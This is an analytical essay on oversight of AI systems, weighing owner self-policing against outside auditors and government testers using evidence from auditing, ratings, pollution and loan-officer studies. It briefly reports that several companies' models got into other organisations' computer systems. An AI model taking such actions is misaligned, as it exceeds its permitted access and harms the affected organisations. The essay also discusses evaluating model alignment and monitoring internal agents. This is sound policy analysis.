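In the United States, the White House has recently asked AI companies to oversee themselves without any such penalty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord came after several of these companies reported that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems.

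Supporters of owner oversight base their case partly on companies' responsibility for their own systems. According to Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, Trump said he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the executives understood they had to do it. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have stressed that each company must make its own products safe. Huang also made a commercial argument at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, a company that releases a dangerous system loses its customers' trust, and the people who run it know that better than any official. Trump also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation.

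Other supporters argue that less regulation will help the industry grow. Trump has promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and he considers developing it essential to winning a race with China. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes a gathering in San Francisco in early October, where founders and investors said the hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies that build AI for defence and security. These are reasons to want less regulation, but they are not evidence that founders, including those who supervise their own AI agents, would catch faults that others would miss.

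The accord also relies less on owners than talk of self-policing suggests. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The last three layers resemble those banks built to separate oversight from profit. The companies still decide how to do all this and whether they have done it well enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

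Events that autumn support both sides. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, so the people in charge can stop a system quickly and sometimes do. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the executives had the knowledge and authority that supporters of owner oversight value, but did not use them. The following week, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. Such fear can weaken an owner's oversight of a large firm, because she depends on employees to tell her what is happening there.

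Reputation may also discipline AI companies less than Huang implies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This distrust had evidently not deterred investors, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them that month at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

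Limited liability weakens the argument further, especially when a firm is close to insolvency. Suppose the owner of the lending firm can lose only the capital she has in it, and the two systems have the same gains and losses as the two assets in the extension:

| Owner's capital in the firm | Expected reward, safe system | Expected reward, risky system | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.5 million | €400,000 | −€100,000 | Safe |
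| €1 million | €400,000 | €200,000 | Safe |
| €500,000 | €400,000 | €500,000 | Risky |
| €100,000 | €560,000 | €740,000 | Risky |

She switches to the risky system when her capital falls below about €670,000, even though her character and knowledge haven't changed. A run of bad loans could take her below that amount within a year, making her a worse overseer just as the firm's problems became more serious. A founder who has spent mostly investors' money may start below that threshold. Owners who have pledged their homes to the bank, as many small-business owners do, have more to lose than their capital in the firm, so they will be more careful.

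The largest developers could cause far more harm than their companies are worth. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a disaster cost the world $20 trillion, shareholders of a company worth $2 trillion could lose at most $2 trillion on their shares, or 10% of the harm, well below the 29% in the extension. The people who run the company would also suffer, so they have a strong reason to avoid such a disaster, but they would weigh their own share of the harm against gains that go largely to them.

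Owners behave better after a failure has hurt their reputation or got them sued, or when they fear a failure they have seen happen to someone else. They can't learn this way to prevent an irreversible failure of a kind that has never happened before. Even with lesser harms, reputation and lawsuits may work too slowly. David Robinson, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work until he resigned, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". A lawsuit over one model could take years, and by then the company would have replaced that model many times.

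## The case for relying on outsiders

Some people think that belonging to a firm disqualifies both a salaried risk officer and an owner-manager from overseeing its AI system. The officer depends on the firm for his pay, promotion and job, and the owner profits from the system. On this view, oversight must come from people whom the firm neither chooses nor pays, such as government inspectors, university researchers, or auditors whom a public body assigns.

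Outsiders can also notice harm that people inside the firm have little reason to look for. An inspector whose job is to protect applicants could review the loan applications that a lender's AI system refused, find the ones it wrongly turned down and report those errors to a regulator. If the lender then had to halt the system for a week and lost fees, her pay would not fall.

Outsiders have a good record of finding such harm. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit academics, journalists and campaigners with some of the most striking discoveries of bias in hiring, housing and criminal justice software. Companies have sometimes punished insiders for similar work. Raji and colleagues note that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. These researchers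 were salaried and did not run the business, much like the detached officer whom supporters of separation recommend.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a more radical conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (those that build the most capable models). The main objection is that this would remove the people with the most access. Safety staff can see a model, and the tests it failed, months before the public does. Once they resign, their knowledge quickly goes out of date, because leading companies release a new model about every two months. Their employer may also replace them with people who worry less about safety.

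An employer loses more when such people leave if they had real power to stop things, such as by delaying a release. A researcher whose warnings go unread gives up only her access by resigning, and she may do more good by telling the public what she knows.

### Auditors whom the firm hires

Most outside oversight today comes from people the company has hired, though the usual terms make this hard to see. Raji and colleagues call an audit "first-party" when a company audits its own products, "second-party" when a customer or other contractual partner does the audit, and "third-party" when an ostensibly independent body does it. A consultant whom the company selects and pays may count as a third party, even though the company can decline to hire that consultant again.

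Financial auditors have worked under this arrangement for decades. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before it collapsed. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most compromised auditors lose their independence unintentionally, through a process of "moral seduction". In this process, an auditor who wants to keep a client interprets doubtful evidence a little more favorably each year without noticing that his standards have moved. If the paper is right, threats of punishment have a limited effect, because an auditor who believes his own report doesn't expect to be punished.

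Credit rating agencies offer a cleaner test, because one of them changed who paid it. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings of corporate bonds, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in large fees. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, the change can't be explained by borrowers becoming safer, but the comparison doesn't show whether the lower or the higher ratings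 were more accurate.

A company can also shop around for a lenient evaluator. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recall in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that before the 2008 crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for a package of mortgages could take it to another agency. They expect AI companies that choose their own evaluators to do the same. Even if every evaluator is honest, some may be stricter than others, and if the company hires the most lenient, the public will see a lenient report.

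### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when firms stop choosing their auditors comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant picked its auditor and paid him. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they changed four things:

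1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, as judged by these re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest people.

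Average emissions from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. These cuts matter more to the case for outsiders than the accurate reports do, because they show that firms changed their behaviour when they could no longer buy a clean report.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A calculation with invented numbers suggests why they might work better together. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of €20,000 a year from the lending firm and expects to keep the contract for five more years. He finds a serious fault in the firm's AI system and knows that the firm will replace him if he reports it, so reporting it would cost him €100,000. If a false report has a 1 in 50 chance of coming to light, only a penalty above €5 million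 would make honesty pay. If re-checks raise the chance to 1 in 5, a penalty above €500,000 is enough. If the firm has no say in who audits it, he loses nothing by reporting the fault, so even a small penalty is enough.

AI systems are harder to measure than chimney emissions. Competent engineers who sample the same gas should get similar readings, which can be compared with a legal limit. But competent evaluators may disagree about whether a lending model treats applicants fairly, or whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon, so a re-check that contradicts the original report doesn't prove that the first evaluator was lenient. Random assignment also requires many qualified auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the supply of AI evaluators as small, with heavy overlap between the evaluators and the staff of frontier companies.

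### Who picks, who pays and who sees the result

American lawmakers passed several measures on outside assessment of AI in 2026. Most regulate the assessors' independence but leave firms to choose and pay them.

Illinois went furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires some developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's safety and disclosure rules. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require such audits.

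The Illinois developer still selects and pays the auditor. A rule bars fees that depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year, and the audit provision doesn't limit how long one auditor may serve. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but may first remove trade secrets and other sensitive material. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for further access, but the developer may redact that material too.

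The audit is also narrow. Each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor checks whether it has followed the framework and the Act's other rules, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power inside the company, which could expose those who don't, but the auditor can't halt a model directly. The Act covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it wouldn't help a household whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejected.

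California chose to build up the profession before requiring any firm to use it. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A firm may pay one at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the findings. Firms have an incentive to hire one because an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from the system. Each verifier must report yearly to the state on its methods and any changes in its funding, but need not publish what it found at a particular firm.

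From 2029, a companion law bans anyone from selling certain AI audits without first registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a firm while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and from assessing a firm that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law dropped the first of these rules and replaced the second with a general test of whether a relationship would impair the auditor's independence. An auditor can therefore sign a favourable report in March and start work for the same firm in April. Such a job is the sort of side payment that Landier and colleagues feared between traders and risk managers.

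Connecticut's HB 5222 created a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to assess AI systems against state standards. According to Kalkar and colleagues, participation is voluntary, and firms that pass gain some evidentiary support in civil cases. At the federal level, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Kalkar and colleagues describe who would license the verifiers under these two measures, but not who would pay them or receive their reports.

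| Measure | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The state regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer in full; the state and public with redactions |
| California SB 813 | The firm, from verifiers the state has designated | The firm | The firm, with no duty to publish |
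| California AB 1405 | The client, from registered auditors | The client | The audited firm |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state approves up to five verifiers; firms volunteer | Not given in the survey | Courts, if the firm relies on the result |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | The Commerce Department licenses verifiers | Not given in the survey | Not given in the survey |

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the enacted laws are weakest in the two columns on choice and payment. Designation and registration can keep out incompetent auditors and punish corrupt ones, but they do little about an auditor's ordinary wish to keep a client.

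### Making firms pay without letting them choose

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system much closer to the one in Gujarat. A law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex systems. An administrator independent of the companies would invite qualified verifiers to bid for each assessment, judge their competence before their price, and rotate the work among them. A company could object to a verifier that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Verifiers would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. They would earn no bonus for finding more faults, since that would bias them toward finding faults. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block.

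Each part of the scheme has a precedent. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and drug makers have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Both arrangements depend on the fees being compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so a compulsory fund would bring business to their field. This interest is a reason to examine the cost of the scheme, which would need several institutions that don't yet exist. A small lender could hardly afford a full assessment.

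Meta's Oversight Board shows how far a company's voluntary funding can go towards making an overseer independent. The Board hears appeals from users of Facebook and Meta's other platforms against decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put an initial $130 million, intended to last six years, into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. The trust, not Meta, employs the Board's members under contract, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. Individual members are therefore better protected than most bank risk officers.

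The trust still runs out of money unless Meta adds to it, as Meta did in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill. A member with a secure contract has nothing to fear from one unpopular decision, but the Board as a whole has reason to stay useful to Meta. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but may reject its advice on general policy, where most of the money is at stake. An AI company could copy the trust and give its outside overseers secure pay and tenure, while still making every decision about which models to release.

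### Access and evaluators inside the laboratories

An independent outsider may know very little about the system. The team assessing the lending firm's AI system would need the lender's records of complaints and missed repayments, as well as the developer's account of how it built and tested the model. The lender may not have the developer's account. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer to extract data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not provide a complete and timely answer.

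Developers have also limited evaluators' access to their models and the time allowed for testing. Kalkar and colleagues would let a verifier report, as a valid result, that the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a company that withheld the worst documents might receive a better report than one that shared everything. They would also have an arbitrator settle disputes over access. The Illinois law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict the notes they take.

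In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a different solution, which was to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could watch a model during development, when it is still easy to change, and could talk to staff directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they examine how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intended.

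Embedding answers the objection to Bengio's advice, because it puts someone with no career at the company close to the evidence. But it also recreates part of the problem, because the company decides whom to admit, what they may see and when they must leave. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner for its evaluations and has promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", without defining "enough". Disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. An evaluator who works beside the same engineers for a year may also come to share their view of which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry about this even where no money is involved, because evaluators and frontier staff often belong to the same social circles.

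Whether embedded evaluators count as overseers depends on what happens after a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include a duty to fix the faults testers find and a way to tell people outside the company about a failed test. An evaluator with neither has excellent knowledge but almost no causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' terms.

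Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models before release. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But it also has a reason to exaggerate them, or to agree with its rivals to test each other leniently, so its findings would need the same kind of re-check that kept Gujarat's auditors honest.

### A standards body run by the industry

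The three largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have meanwhile planned an outside body of their own. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

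According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would accredit the auditors. The organisers had not agreed whether it should also run tests itself. They did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be among the first companies it assessed. Some people in the industry feared that its standards would shut out smaller rivals. The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator, but dropped the plan after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed new rules.

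The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. An AI body without a government supervisor would have neither compulsory membership nor that oversight. Its members could leave if it became too strict, and the auditors it accredited would know that their clients had founded it. It could still do useful work on shared methods and accident reports, because the companies all have an interest in learning from each other's failures.

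### Government testers have bosses too

Public inspectors seem to avoid these problems, because taxpayers fund them and no company can dismiss them. In the United States, the task belongs to a small division of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to its science and technology director and its national cyber director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report, citing two unnamed former government officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

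Although the White House does not earn fees from AI models, a report that a leading model was dangerous would embarrass the president, because he has asked the industry to police itself. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress findings to suit technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

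Job security at the centre is also poor. A new director lost the post within days of his appointment in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders cannot check without published reports.

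Public testers can also fail without political pressure. Raji and colleagues describe how the government's standards institute tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between groups. It started measuring this only after outside researchers had published an audit, and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

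The centre's reporting line would matter more if Congress gave the centre power over private verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Commerce Department license them, and a separate draft bill from June 2026 would give most of that job to the centre. An administration that wanted lenient assessments could then get them by deciding who keeps a licence, without changing any report. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body may need protection from political changes and government budget limits, and they would not let it carry out assessments itself.

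## Does a financial stake distort judgement?

An owner who oversees her own AI system may say that she knows she has a stake and corrects for any bias it causes. Supporters of separation and of outside oversight doubt that even an honest person can do this. If she can, firms need to guard only against dishonest overseers, and spot checks and penalties may be enough. Otherwise, somebody else has to make the judgement, however honest she is.

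Suppose a pilot suggests that the lending firm's AI system approves too many people who can't repay. The head might understand this and cheat by hiding the results. Or she might point out that the pilot ran during an unusually bad winter and sincerely conclude that the system is safe. She may be right about the winter. But if she would never have looked for such a flaw in a pilot with good results, her judgement is biased, and she has no way of noticing. Punishment can deter cheating, but it does little about a bias she hasn't noticed, as with auditors who drift towards a client's view.

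### Private estimates that follow the role

Psychologists have tested for unnoticed bias by paying people to judge accurately. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review several such experiments they ran with colleagues. Pairs of people read the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly decided who would play the plaintiff and who the defendant. Before negotiating a settlement, each person privately guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a small bonus for a close guess. Plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants on average, though neither gained from a skewed guess.

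In a later experiment, some pairs read the file before they learned their roles. Only 6% of them failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. This suggests that the bias forms as people read. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to selective evaluation of information, in which people give more weight to facts that favour their side. An owner who oversees an AI system is in a similar position to the pairs who knew their roles from the start, because she knows which side she is on before she sees any test results.

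People can correct for this kind of bias, at least when someone makes them do it. In the same research, the share of negotiators who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4% when the researchers asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether people who have worked for one side can later judge impartially. They divided 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients on its price, then privately estimated its value for the experimenters alone to see. The experimenters asked the agents to be as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14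 million.

The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how far their roles had moved their estimates, the sellers' agents said they had gone up by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents said they had gone down by $0.13 million. These reported shifts explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. The agents knew they were biased and had a reason to correct for it, but they had little idea how much to correct. In a further experiment with the same company, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were.

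Some of these results complicate the case for separation. Moore and colleagues gave some agents a flat fee of $9, paid others according to the price their client obtained, and let clients decide afterwards how much to pay the rest. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on the flat fee also leaned towards their clients, although they gained nothing by it. An AI overseer on a fixed salary who works for the product team might likewise come to see the system as the team does. But the experiment had only 56 agents across the three schemes and a few dollars at stake, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. The effect of the role is better established, since it appeared in both experiments and, in a weaker form, among professional auditors who imagined that the company under audit had hired them.

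### Disclosing the stake

An owner who can't correct for her own bias might declare her stake so that other people can correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea with six jars of coins and 147 students, who each played either an adviser or an estimator. The advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. The estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more if their own estimate was accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of their estimators learned this.

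The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in his dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports what the advisers suggested, and how far they went above their own private estimates:

| Advisers earned more if the estimate was | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Suggestion compared with the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
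| High | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may expect the estimator to discount their advice and raise it to compensate. Advisers may also feel less obliged to hold back once the other person has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. The estimators did not discount the advice enough. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, students estimated the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the person who supplied the figure had wanted to mislead them made no significant difference.

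Later experiments gave mixed results on how general this is. The same three researchers found both mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three studies by other researchers in which disclosure helped. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their clients learned the true values. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting the client first.

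Cain and Banker reply that these experiments mostly detected deliberate lying. In the first two, the advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so anyone who suggested a figure outside it was plainly lying. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug probably believes in it, and can seldom be shown to be lying in this way. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the distinction is fair. It also fits the findings of Deck and Tracy, who returned to the coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

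Disclosing an AI overseer's financial stake is most useful when somebody can later check her decisions against what happened. A regulator who knows that the head of the lending firm profits from its system could inspect more of the firm's files. A refused applicant can do very little with the same information because she has no second opinion about her creditworthiness.

People who write conflict-of-interest rules may be biased too. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a team that included Loewenstein found that physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when they judged such rules for their own professions. Loewenstein concluded that professionals should help draft the rules but not control them.

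### Loan officers with volume bonuses

Students who guess at coins for pocket money may not behave like professionals. Loan officers are a better comparison because they do much of what an AI overseer does. They look at a score and some evidence about an applicant, then decide whether to approve the loan.

In 2004, a large American bank wanted its small-business loan officers in New England to find new customers. From January 2005 it cut the fixed salary of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus. The bonus formula gave half its weight to the value of their loans, and a quarter each to the number of loans and the speed of their decisions. The bank chose the officers whose personnel records were on one of its two old computer systems. This was not a random draw, but in the year before the change the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans. Agarwal and Ben-David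 (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, compared the two groups using data on more than 30,000 applications.

The officers with bonuses attracted hardly any more applications, and no better ones, but they approved more of them. The number of loans rose by 31%, their average size by 15%, and the default rate by 24%. These officers lent more than the customer had asked for in about 17% of approvals, compared with about 3.5% among the others.

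The new loans looked as safe on paper as the old ones. Agarwal and Ben-David found that the officers gave nearly twice as much weight to outside credit scores as before, and little or none to their own assessments of the borrower. They infer that the officers ignored bad impressions from interviews and other "soft" information that no score captures. They couldn't observe those impressions, but it is hard to see what else would make loans with the same scores default more often. The scores also stopped predicting default for these officers' loans, partly because the officers were lending larger sums than the bank had experience with. A lender that tests an AI system on cautious officers' loans could likewise find that the system stops predicting default after the officers' pay changes.

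As a safeguard, the bank took away an officer's bonus if more than 5% of their approvals failed a later quality review, but defaults still rose. The risk-management division, which checked the pilot every month, noticed the rise and advised the bank to end the scheme in early 2006. The bank put everyone back on a fixed salary.

These data don't show whether the officers knew they were making bad loans, but an experiment in India comes closer to showing this. For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited experienced loan officers from commercial banks and had them make 14,675 decisions on real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed these applications and knew how the loans had turned out, so the researchers could pay the officers according to the results. They randomly varied the pay scheme between sessions.

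The officers also rated the risk of each application, and these ratings did not affect their pay. When they earned money for each approval, they rated the same loans as safer, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Cole and colleagues think the officers were uncomfortable approving loans they believed were bad, and so came to believe the loans were better. The officers may instead have just wanted their paperwork to look consistent. Either way, a manager who relied on the ratings might mistake a worse set of loans for a safer one.

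Hiring a different kind of person may not help much. Some officers screened more carefully than others under every pay scheme, but Cole and colleagues found that optimistic, overconfident and cautious officers all responded to the incentives in much the same way.

### How officers got a score to pass

A bank might try to solve this problem by taking the decision away from the officer. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that had done so for its consumer loans. Between May 2008 and June 2010 its officers handled 242,011 applications, and each went through the following process:

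1. The officer entered the applicant's details, including income, costs, assets and debts.
2. The system combined them with other data, such as an outside credit score, into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst).
3. If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer could not override it.
4. The officer could, however, change the details and ask for a new rating.
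5. If the new rating passed, the officer could make the loan. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt.

A loan officer could earn a bonus of up to 25% of her salary, based on how much she lent and on what terms, not on whether customers repaid. Another unit took over each loan once she had made it. The bank ranked its officers against each other at least once a week. It checked the documents behind a random sample of loans, but only after the loans were made.

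Berg and colleagues give an example from 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11. An officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The system rated the application 12 and rejected it. The officer raised the income figure to €1,950 and cut the debt figure to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11. She then seems to have had second thoughts, because she turned the loan down herself and changed the debts to €19,000. The system rejected the application again. She put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan. Anyone who later read the official file would have seen a customer with €10,000 of debt and a system that had applied its rule correctly.

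The researchers could see all this because one risk-management system had recorded every attempt. Most officers did not know about it, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it.

Officers often have honest reasons to re-enter data, such as a typing error or a payslip that arrives late. To separate correction from manipulation, Berg and colleagues examined what happened in January 2009, when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Honest errors should have stayed about as common as before. But applications that first scored 12, which would have passed in December and now failed, went through 0.83 more attempts on average. The number of attempts hardly changed for applications that first scored between 1 and 11, which passed under either cut-off.

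The other test compares default rates. If officers were correcting mistakes, a loan that took many attempts should be no riskier than another loan with the same final rating. Among loans that just passed the old cut-off, 7.1% of those with one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 12.2% of those with more than two. At the new cut-off, the figures were 7.8% and 10.1%. Two notches inside the cut-off, where officers had no need to cheat, the difference almost disappeared. Defaults were also higher when the officer had re-entered the data quickly, and when she had lowered the customer's recorded debts or costs, which she could do by leaving something out.

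*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers who were behind on their sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. All the officers had the same kind of bonus, so the study can't show how often officers on a plain salary would have manipulated. The weekly rankings may also have mattered as much as the money.

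Much of this looks deliberate, unlike the bias in the laboratory. It is also almost the opposite of automation bias, since the officers rejected the system's answer when they didn't like it. The bank had removed their discretion over the decision but still let them control the system's inputs. An AI product team could likewise rerun a safety test with small changes until the model passed, and report only the last run. A firm can make this harder by keeping a record of every attempt, but someone who doesn't share in the bonus has to read it.

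### When a stake improves judgement

At both banks, the officers shared in the gains from lending and lost little or nothing when a loan went bad. The defence of owner oversight applies to people who also bear the losses, and the Indian experiment gives it some support.

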